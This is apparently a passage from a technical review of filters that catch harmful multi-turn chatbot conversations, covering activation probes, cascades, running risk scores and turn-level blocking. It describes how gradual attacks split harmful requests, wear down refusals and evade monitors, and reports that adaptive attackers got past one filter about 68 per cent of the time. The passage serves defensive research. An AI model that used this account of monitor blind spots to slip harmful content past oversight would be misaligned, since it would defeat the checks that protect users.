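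It is less clear that activations contain much that a filter couldn't get from the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a chatbot's answer. Some detectors used the chatbot's original activations, and others used activations from altered reruns of the same transcripts. The original activations gave an AUC at most 0.014 higher than the best altered version. The reruns used the same chatbot, so the study didn't test a text filter. Still, the fact that a probe needs little compute is a firmer reason to use one than any extra information in the activations.

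### From token scores to one score

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several ways of combining the token scores at Google DeepMind. The simplest is mean pooling. With n tokens, activations x_j at token j and learned weights w, the score is

(1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

Attention pooling learns two sets of weights. One set, q, determines how much a token counts, and the other, v, determines its score:

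Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation after a small neural network has processed it. A probe usually has several such pairs of weights, called heads, and adds up their results. MultiMax keeps only the highest token score for each head h:

Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of m consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. With token scores v_j and token weights α_j, it is

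max_t [ Σ_j α_j v_j / Σ_j α_j ], with j running from t − m + 1 to t

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method with equal weights. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights and used windows of ten tokens.

The earlier dilution example had ten harmful tokens scoring +5 among harmless ones scoring −1. The table applies each method to it with a single head, assuming that the ten tokens are consecutive and that attention gives any token scoring +5 twenty times the weight of the others. In the last column, only one harmless token scores +5 by mistake.

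| | 10 harmful tokens in 20 | 10 in 1,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 1 stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −0.94 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 4.71 | 0.01 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| MultiMax | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means, equal weights | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

Attention pooling delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. Dilution doesn't affect MultiMax, but MultiMax lets one stray token count as much as a whole insult. Taking the mean over a rolling window avoids both problems in this example, although weighting the tokens within the window by attention would give the stray token a score of 3.14.

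Methods that keep only the highest score also cannot add up several faint signs. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to recognise conversations with serious consequences, such as those about someone's health. Mean and attention pooling were among the best methods, while the two methods that kept a maximum came close to the best on only one dataset. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the label often depended on the whole conversation. A method that works well for detecting a plain insult in the thirtieth exchange may therefore work poorly for a user who mentions losing sleep while discussing one topic and drifting from friends while discussing another.

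None of these methods has to reread the session when a new token arrives. For attention pooling, Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update its running average A with

new A = A + β(v − A)

where v is the new token's score and β is its share of the total weight so far. The cost per token stays the same however long the session gets.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests can closely resemble legitimate security work, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

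The published breakdown of the training set lists 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues say they also trained on harmless security questions and conversations, but the breakdown gives no number for these. They chose each threshold using only short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data.

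The test set included multi-turn conversations and very long inputs, neither of which was used to choose the threshold. The harmless long inputs were mostly program code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far longer than a typical chat. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began harmlessly or ambiguously and became openly malicious. Their harmless counterparts developed in a similar way without turning malicious. All of these conversations were about computer security, so the test did not cover topic shifts.

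| Errors (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 63.3 | 8.2 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 35.9 | 3.3 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 29.3 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax | 30.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Rolling means with attention | 26.3 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Probe found by automated search | 32.1 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
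| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 13.5 | 19.7 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a filter | 20.9 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 0.2 |

The attention probe missed 87.9 per cent of harmful long inputs. MultiMax missed almost none, but its false alarm rate was 7.8 per cent, up from zero. The improvement was much smaller on multi-turn attacks. The percentages there are consistent with a test set of 259 harmful and 61 harmless conversations, which would mean MultiMax caught 14 more attacks than attention pooling did, with the same number of false alarms.

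Changing a probe's scoring method after training can work badly. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling and then scored the test set with MultiMax, the probe missed only 2.7 per cent of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 70.5 per cent of the harmless conversations. The threshold may partly explain the false positives, because they chose it using short prompts and the highest token score tends to rise with length.

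Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with rolling means for further work. It did well on long inputs but missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many but raised 12 false alarms, compared with the probe's 7. Because the test included only 61 harmless conversations, the probe's actual false-alarm rate could be from about 5 to 22 per cent, so the test doesn't establish which filter is better for conversations.

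They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and diverse training data. They tested the effect of the data directly only once, by adding long inputs to the attention probe's training. This reduced the probe's miss rate from 87.9 to 1.3 per cent on long attacks and from 35.9 to 29.3 per cent on multi-turn attacks, but made training 22 times as expensive. They did not train the same probe with and without the 41 multi-turn attacks, so how much those examples helped is unknown.

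Other research suggests that training probes on conversations can greatly improve their performance on conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a chatbot still lacks information it needs to answer. Probes trained on single questions had AUCs of 0.20 to 0.55 on conversations for three of the four models tested, while probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93. However, the labels were largely predictable from features such as the number of turns, so the higher score may partly reflect how the researchers built the conversations.

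*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a few positive examples (here, harmful ones) may be enough to train a probe if the training data contains many negative ones. That experiment used spam, which is much easier to recognise than an insult whose target appears three topics earlier.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one kind of misuse, that many of its results have wide margins of error, and that it does not fully solve the problem of multi-turn conversations. Each probe reads a single layer, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that using more layers improved detection. The probes also judge only the input, and the study did not test whether they could stop a reply partway through. In the slug conversation, such a probe would score "And the ones next door?" but not the answer about clearing them out.

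### A cascade with two thresholds

Probes are usually too inaccurate to act on their own. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43 per cent of the serious conversations, while the best language model caught 55 per cent. A cascade combines the two by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a language model. With a probe score p and two thresholds, the rule is

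- pass the text if p ≤ τ₁
- use the language model's verdict if τ₁ < p < τ₂
- flag the text if p ≥ τ₂

If the probe costs c_p per text, the language model costs c_L, and the cascade sends on a share d of the texts, the average cost is

c_p + d × c_L

Suppose checking a text costs one cent with the language model and a ten-thousandth of that with the probe. Checking 100,000 texts with the language model alone costs $1,000. A cascade in which the probe checks every text and sends 8 per cent of them to the language model costs 10 cents for the probe and $80 for the language model.

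These proportions resemble those in the Gemini study, where the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error of 2.64 per cent for the selected probe and 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8 per cent of the inputs to Flash brought the error below 2.04 per cent. An appendix gives the share for this setting as about 3 per cent, which would cost $30 in the example above. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

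Most of the settings compared had overlapping margins of error, so the cascade's advantage is uncertain. Sending more cases to Flash eventually increased the error, because the probe had been right about some cases that Flash got wrong. The study gives no separate error rate for the cascade on multi-turn conversations.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends everything to the language model. They then shift the lowest-scoring cases to the probe, which passes them, and the highest-scoring cases, which it flags. At each step, the method expands whichever end adds less error per language-model call avoided. The thresholds depend on the labelled examples, so if these contain only single prompts, the lower threshold may end up above the scores of harmful replies that depend on an earlier topic.

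McKenzie and colleagues used a simpler rule, sending the language model the cases closest to the probe's median score. That makes sense on their test sets, where half the cases were serious. But if one session in 1,000 is harmful, the median session is almost certainly harmless, and the language model would review sessions that had raised no concern. An operator should instead choose thresholds based on how serious the mistakes would be on realistic traffic.

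The language model also needs its own test on long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors on records of software agent sessions lasting 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. In the Gemini study, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.4 per cent of the long attacks. A second filter with that weakness would let through many of the sessions that the probe had correctly flagged.

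### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and reply filters with an exchange classifier because a reply's meaning can depend on the prompt. The classifier first checks the prompt, then checks each batch of tokens in the reply together with the text before it, so it can stop the chatbot partway through an answer. Caching keeps the computation for these repeated checks manageable.

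The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing prompt filter could already do the job. But it was larger than the old reply filter, so the system cost 50 per cent more to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller classifier in front of it, at about a third of the cost per exchange, and sent on only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged. This was about 10 per cent of the traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

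1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage uses about 77 per cent of that. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses close to zero compute, and sends 5.5 per cent of the traffic on to the second stage. Average compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two raw scores:

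final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the Gemini cascade, the probe can flag an input by itself. Here, a high probe score first triggers a check by the classifier, but the probe's score can still outweigh the classifier's result.

| | Cost compared with the old system (%) | Serious failures per 1,000 hostile queries | Live traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 100.0 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
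| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

According to Anthropic, the final system would add about 1 per cent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The compute savings are large, but there is little evidence that the final system is more robust than the two before it. The failure rates in the last three rows come from only 2, 5 and 1 failures, so chance could explain the differences.

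The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, which the system scored without blocking anything. Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent figure as the refusal rate for harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If some of the refused queries were harmful, there were fewer false alarms than refusals. Even at this rate, about 1 per cent of 20-exchange sessions would contain a refusal if refusals were independent.

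The way Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe could help an engineer who has labels only for whole conversations. Ordinary training on such labels would push the probe's score for an innocent opening towards the middle, because harmful and harmless exchanges can begin the same way. Their method first averages the raw scores over 16 tokens, then gives the average z_t at token t the weight

exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

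where s runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. Most of the training signal then comes from the passages that the probe finds most suspicious, and it can learn to leave the innocent opening alone. The same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

On about 7,000 hostile exchanges, the probe performed almost as well as the larger classifier. Their errors were also less similar than those of two text classifiers, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which suggests it reacted partly to the subject. The second stage can correct such mistakes before they affect the user.

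All these results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues say the exchange classifier judges replies in the context of the full conversation, but they do not report results by number of turns or test topic shifts. The design should suit the slug conversation if the policy covers insults and the classifier receives the opening message.

### What the first stage lets through

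A cascade cannot catch a harmful reply that its first stage confidently passes. Suppose the probe flags 50 of 100 harmful sessions, sends 30 to the language model and passes 20. If the language model catches 27 of the 30, the cascade catches 77 in total. A perfect language model would raise that to only 80. Lowering τ₁ would send some of the 20 missed sessions to the language model, along with many more harmless ones.

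The first stage therefore has to suit the kind of content being missed. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast topic filter as the first stage of similar systems. This works for policies about a particular subject, such as biology. It would be a poor first stage for catching insults, because it could classify the slug reply as gardening and never pass it to the larger filter.

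These designs catch plain harm late in a conversation most easily, since a probe with rolling means can detect a short passage in a very long input. They can also catch harm by reference if the chatbot has resolved the reference and the probe has learned to detect it in the activations. Neither the Gemini study nor Anthropic's tested harm by reference separately. An engineer can test it with the same benign-twin comparison that shows whether a commercial filter uses the history.

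The evidence is weaker for harm spread over several replies. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* suggests that the stronger signals it found in later turns may come from more openly harmful messages. If so, those signals would not help with the taunting song, whose requests never become openly harmful.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes a signal for harm that builds up gradually. After turn t, it measures how far the activations a have moved since the previous turn:

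v_t = (a_t − a_{t−1}) / Δt

An ordinary change of subject presumably moves the activations too, so a filter that uses this signal should be trained on many harmless topic shifts.

Scattered warning signs may be the hardest for a cascade to catch. Each sign is faint, so the probe may pass every exchange with high confidence, and the language model would then never process them together. Mean or attention pooling over the whole session could combine the signs but risks diluting them.

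An operator can find out what the first stage misses by sending a small random sample of passed sessions to the second filter. In the cost example, if the probe passes 90,000 of the 100,000 texts, checking 1 per cent of them adds 900 calls, or $9. If harm is very rare, such a sample may contain no harmful sessions, so it is also worth running the labelled test conversations through the probe and counting, for each kind of miss, how many score below τ₁.

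## Keeping a risk score across turns and acting on it

A cascade that judges each exchange separately discards a faint warning sign as soon as it passes it. A running risk score keeps that evidence in one number, which the filter updates after every exchange. The simplest version adds the risk g of the latest exchange to what remains of the old score:

new score = δ × old score + g

Here δ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old evidence fades. Suppose the worried user gives three warning signs that score 0.3 each, ten exchanges apart. If δ = 1, nothing fades and the signs add up to 0.9. If δ = 0.8, the total is 0.34, because the first two signs have almost disappeared by the time the third arrives. But without fading, a harmless session of 40 exchanges that score 0.02 each reaches 0.8. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), the score in *THRD* (2026), another multi-turn defence, fades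 with time.

No sum of this kind can catch the taunting song, because each exchange in it scores close to zero. *Cognitive Firewall* also cites an analysis that found averaging the risk of individual turns "insufficient by construction". A filter needs signals from the whole session to catch the song.

### Three signals of accumulating risk

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, the preprint by Mishra and colleagues, proposes such signals. It says that a session shows conversational risk accumulation if it meets three conditions:

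- The session breaks the policy.
- Every exchange, judged alone, scores below the filter's threshold: max g(t_i) < τ.
- Some score G that also uses the earlier exchanges reaches its own threshold: max G(t_i | earlier exchanges) ≥ θ.

The last condition is weak because a score that is always high would meet it. To be useful, it needs a limit on false alarms.

The framework measures three things after each exchange. The first is distance from the opening topic. A language model converts the user's opening request and a summary of the current conversation into lists of numbers, e₀ and e_t, that represent their meaning. The distance is

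S₁ = 1 − (e₀ · e_t) / (‖e₀‖ ‖e_t‖)

It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and can reach 2.

The second is how much the chatbot has disclosed about people, organisations and places. For a person, the framework tracks name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each fact adds 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The disclosure signal is

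S₂ = Σ_k w_k a_k² / Σ_k w_k^max

where w_k is the weight of the facts disclosed about person k, a_k is the share of the tracked facts disclosed, and w_k^max is the weight of a complete profile. Squaring a_k makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts.

The third is whether refusals are becoming rarer. The framework marks each reply 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, fits a straight line through the last six marks, and reverses the sign of the slope to get S₃. The preprint defines 1 as a refusal in one place and as an answer in another, but the formula works only if 1 means a refusal.

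With the default weights, the combined score is

0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and κ controls how strongly the score reacts to a change in refusals. The suggested warning level is 0.45.

### One update by hand

Suppose a user asks an office assistant for help with a surprise party for a colleague, then for details about her. The assistant refuses in its second and third replies but then starts answering. By its seventh reply it has disclosed her name, employer and role, and in its eighth it adds her working hours.

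In this invented example, name and employer are public, role is internal, location and schedule are confidential, and contact details are restricted. A complete profile therefore weighs 0.95. If the similarity to the opening topic is now 0.4 and κ = 5, the update after the eighth reply is:

- Topic distance: S₁ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which becomes 0.30 after halving.
- Disclosures: S₂ = 0.40 × (4/6)² / 0.95 = 0.187.
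- Refusals: the last six marks are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their slope is −0.143, and σ(5 × 0.143) = 0.671.
- Combined score: 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.187 + 0.20 × 0.671 = 0.323.

The table continues the session for two more replies.

| Reply | New fact | Topic distance | Disclosures | Refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Role | 0.250 | 0.053 | 0.758 | 0.263 |
| 8 | Working hours | 0.300 | 0.187 | 0.671 | 0.323 |
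| 9 | Location | 0.300 | 0.439 | 0.500 | 0.402 |
| 10 | Contact details | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.655 |

The score reaches the warning level only when the profile is complete. The refusal signal falls while the assistant keeps complying, because six answers in a row have no trend. The signal is also 0.5 for a chatbot that has never refused anything, which adds 0.10 to the score of every ordinary session. The preprint's example of a harmless session averages only 0.076, so it evidently comes from a different calculation.

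The disclosure signal can also be diluted. If the session had named four more colleagues but given no other details about them, the signal after the tenth reply would be 0.20 instead of 1.00. The score would be 0.30, and the complete profile would not trigger a warning.

None of the three signals detects the problem in the slug conversation. The topic distance rises while the user talks about slugs, then presumably falls when the user returns to the neighbours, which is when the insult appears. The chatbot discloses no facts about anyone and doesn't refuse any request.

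### How well the hand-weighted score works

On the expanded test set of 2,000 sessions, the default weights gave an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance. Mishra and colleagues then searched for better weights. The best set gave topic distance a weight of 0, disclosures 0.05 and refusals 0.95, and reached an AUROC of 0.784. The search was supposed to keep every weight at 0.05 or more, but the preprint doesn't explain why topic distance got 0.

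Scoring topic distance as risk worked badly on human conversations. When Mishra and colleagues compared 750 gradual attacks with 132 ordinary chats of the same length, the default score had an AUROC of 0.083. Ordinary users changed the subject more than attackers did, so their chats nearly always scored higher. A filter that treats topic changes as risk will therefore raise false alarms on ordinary conversations that change topic, which are the sessions it needs to handle.

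The refusal signal, which had almost all the weight in the best mix, relies on a list of words. Its verdicts matched Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5 per cent of 200 excerpts, with a kappa of 0.00. Llama Guard judges whether text is unsafe, not whether a chatbot is refusing, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the word list is wrong. But an engineer who wanted to use the signal would need a refusal detector tested on refusals.

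### A learned scorer

The preprint's main proposal, CRA-Net, replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network that carries a memory h from one exchange to the next:

h_t = GRU(x_t, h_{t−1}), p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a standard network for sequences, and p_t is the running risk score. The input x_t is eight numbers: the three signals, the length of the reply, its position in the session, the number of newly mentioned people, organisations or places, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from an existing filter. The network receives only these numbers, not the text. If the existing filter processes only the last exchange, the numbers would differ little between the slug conversation and its benign twin.

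In training, every exchange receives the label of the whole session, with later exchanges counting more. In an eight-exchange session, the first counts an eighth as much as the last. Mishra and colleagues also penalise the network if its memory reveals the session's length. A further version also penalises it for revealing the kind of harm in the session, so that the network has to find signs that different kinds share.

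To test this, they trained on four kinds of harm and measured the AUROC on the fifth:

| Kind of harm left out of training | Length penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request split into parts | 0.339 | 0.259 |
| Wearing down refusals | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Build-up of private facts | 0.418 | 0.511 |
| Harmful request after role play | 0.745 | 0.705 |
| Harmful request among unrelated subjects | 0.636 | 0.762 |
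| Average | 0.628 | 0.647 |

Excluding the perfect result for wearing down refusals, the averages are only 0.53 and 0.56. The extra penalty helped with the last kind of harm, which is closest to the topic-shift problem. With only two kinds of harm in training, the simpler version averaged 0.384, so more varied training data probably helps too.

CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic sessions, reached an AUROC of 0.919 on the human-written conversations described earlier. A small Qwen3Guard reading the full transcript reached 0.997, and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different sources, which may have affected all three figures. CRA-Net's threshold, chosen on synthetic sessions, transferred badly, catching 20.7 per cent of the harmful conversations and flagging 1.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

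Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary chats instead. With a threshold of 0.492, chosen on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, the version with both penalties caught every harmful session in the synthetic test and flagged none of those chats. But in the same table, it caught only 90 per cent of harmful sessions at a threshold of 0.476. Raising a threshold can't catch more of the same sessions, so at least one of these results must be wrong or come from different scores. Someone should repeat the experiment before an operator relies on it.

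The speed advantage is small as well. CRA-Net takes 0.2 milliseconds to score an eight-exchange session, but computing its signals takes 73 milliseconds per exchange at that length and 407 milliseconds per exchange in a 32-exchange session. Llama Guard 3 read a whole eight-exchange transcript in 84 milliseconds. According to the preprint, CRA-Net gives a score after every exchange, but a guard model can too if the operator runs it after every reply. An operator who has the resources to run a guard model on the full session should probably start with that, and use CRA-Net's signals mainly to help reviewers understand an alert.

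### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

A high score doesn't settle which reply to withhold. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, look for the earliest reply that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim:

t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Here x_t is the conversation so far, including the chatbot's proposed reply, g is the harmful aim, and Suff equals 1 if x_t contains enough information to achieve g. In the taunting song, t* is the reply that gives the rhythm of the chant, so the earlier replies can go through.

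The TurnGate filter judges each reply before the user receives it. *THRD* also evaluates replies, but only after delivery, and uses the result in the next turn, which is too late if the reply has already completed the song.

To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. In the harmful conversations, a program played an attacker who spread a harmful aim over innocent-looking questions, and an evaluator identified the reply that completed it. The harmless conversations use similar technical terms. Each of 800 starting requests produced 20 conversations, which the researchers kept in the same part of the data.

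They first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards and penalties. The filter received a reward for passing replies before t* and for blocking at t*. It received a penalty for missing t*, for blocking a harmless conversation, and for blocking too early. The penalty for blocking too early was smaller the closer the block came to t*.

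| Result (%) | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at t* | Harmless: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 83.4 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 84.0 |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the conversation and reply | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 reading only the user's messages | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 64.8 |
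| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 78.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.8 |

Reinforcement learning halved the misses without blocking many more harmless conversations, but most of the additional catches came too early. The version trained on whole-conversation labels missed even less but interrupted 39 per cent of harmless conversations. This supports labelling each reply separately.

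Qwen3Guard missed 78.8 per cent of these harmful conversations, in which each message was meant to look innocent. A smaller version came close to a perfect ranking in the preprint's tests, but the two results come from different models, measures and material. A near-perfect score on one collection of gradual attacks therefore does not guarantee a similar score on another.

TurnGate still stopped 16.6 per cent of harmless conversations. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held, 100,000 sessions would produce about 82 correct interruptions and 16,600 wrong ones. Ordinary chats should produce far fewer wrong interruptions, because the harmless test conversations were designed to resemble the harmful ones. But no filter can avoid all such errors, because a chemistry student and an attacker can ask the same questions and get the same answers.

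Performance also fell on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3 per cent of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8 per cent for one trained on cybersecurity. On harmful chemistry conversations, the miss rate rose from 11.8 per cent for the version trained on chemistry to 41.2 per cent for the one trained on cybersecurity. An attacker who could adapt after each block succeeded 26 per cent of the time with one round of attempts and nearly 68 per cent with five. A running score should therefore count repeated blocks themselves as evidence of risk.

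This approach suits harm spread over several replies. It doesn't suit the worried user, because no single reply completes anything.

### Keeping an assistant to one subject

The operator of a single-purpose assistant can avoid many of these problems by having it refuse other subjects. A gardening assistant that declines to discuss neighbours would refuse the opening message of the slug conversation, so the later insult would have no target. It would still accept the benign twin, which opens with a complaint about slugs.

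Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built detectors that classify a single user message as on-topic or off-topic, given the developer's description of the assistant. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, so a developer can build a detector before the assistant has any users.

| On 17,201 synthetic examples | Off-topic messages caught (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
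|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model reading both texts together | 99 | 99 |
| Fine-tuned model encoding them separately | 95 | 99 |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic messages | 97 | 94 |
| Similarity of meaning, with a fixed threshold | 42 | 97 |

An instruction to GPT-4o did almost as well as a separate detector, so an operator could start with the instruction. GPT-4o also generated the test examples, although Chua and colleagues report consistent results on examples from other models.

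The two fine-tuned detectors also caught 83 and 99 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. However, Chua and colleagues paired each prompt with a randomly chosen assistant, so most harmless prompts would have been off-topic too. The result is useful to the operator of a narrow assistant, but it isn't evidence that the detectors can identify harmful content. They would presumably let through harmful prompts that are on-topic, such as an insult about gardeners sent to a gardening assistant.

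A good score on ordinary safety tests doesn't guarantee that a guard model will follow such limits. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) report in *Safety Through Reasoning* an average F1 of 0.832 for the guard model WildGuard on safety benchmarks, but only 0.604 on a benchmark that includes bans on financial and tax advice. A model they trained to reason before answering reached 0.876 on the second benchmark. They propose adding training conversations in which a chatbot has to stay on its assigned topic.

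Chua and colleagues tested only single messages and say that multi-turn conversations remain difficult. They also acknowledge that "off-topic" means little for an assistant instructed to chat about anything. A general chatbot therefore can't use this remedy.

Topic limits also need an exception for people in trouble. If the worried user tells a coffee company's assistant that they aren't sleeping or seeing friends, "I can only help with coffee" is a poor reply.

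### When a flag leads to nothing

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), the company acknowledged that its safeguards work in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes OpenAI's example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

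That is a failure of the chatbot. OpenAI also described a detection failure, in which harmful content got through because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege a different failure in their lawsuit against OpenAI. They say the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company did not intervene. If that is accurate, the company lacked a rule for what should happen after a flag, and a lower threshold would only have produced more flags.

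Some of OpenAI's later changes concern that part. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would introduce parental controls and send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Creative Collaboration's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025) reports that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, to respect users' privacy.

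The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives OpenAI's own figures for a later model. The share of suicide-related responses that met the company's standards rose from 77 to 91 per cent, and the model was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. These figures measure the chatbot's responses, so they don't show how many people at risk the classifier found or what happened after it flagged them. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates to address the problem of scattered warning signs, where risk emerges over time through "subtle or evolving cues".

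### Choosing what to do

| Action | Where it fits | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | An open insult, or the reply that completes a harmful whole | The user loses one answer |
| Ask what the user means | An ambiguous question such as "And the ones next door?" | A short delay |
| Switch to a stricter model or instructions | A rising score with no clear violation | Slower or more guarded answers |
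| Send the session to a human reviewer | Serious cases that a model can't settle | Someone reads a private conversation |
| End the session | Repeated attempts to get harmful content | The user loses the conversation |

Mishra and colleagues recommend escalating in steps. The system first warns the user and asks for clarification, then adds obstacles such as confirmations, then moves to a more conservative model or stricter instructions, and finally ends the session and records the reasons. This order makes sense for suspected misuse. For a user who may be suicidal, ending the session could be the worst response, and a warning could sound like an accusation. The operator therefore needs to know the kind of risk as well as the score.

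A chatbot can also redirect the conversation without refusing outright. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent, choose an action and write a reply to match. One version can comply, refuse or give a "safe-redirect". In the slug conversation, a redirect might be "If you mean the people next door, why not ask them round?"

The easiest change is to give the chatbot stricter instructions. *TRACE* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the chatbot to consider what the user is trying to achieve over the whole conversation, and not to refuse merely because a topic is sensitive. An operator could add such instructions only when the score rises. The chatbot may not follow them, though, so the output filter should keep checking its replies.

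When most flags are wrong, human reviewers spend most of their time on harmless sessions. In the earlier example, a filter raised 2,078 flags in 100,000 sessions, of which 80 were correct. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 104 hours. If a second filter kept 72 of the correct flags and 100 of the wrong ones, review would take less than nine hours, but the reviewers would never see the other eight harmful sessions. Reviewers also take time to respond, so the chatbot has to reply suitably to a person in crisis before anyone has read the session.

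An alert should end only after a sustained period of low risk, as Mishra and colleagues suggest. For example, stricter instructions could start at a score of 0.45 and stop only after five exchanges below 0.30. Otherwise, one question about shelves could send the worried user back to the normal settings.

The operator can test the actions by running the filter's labelled test sessions through the complete system and reading what the user would receive. If the filter flags 90 per cent of the worried users but only half of those flagged get a reply that responds to the warning signs, the system has helped 45 per cent of the worried users.
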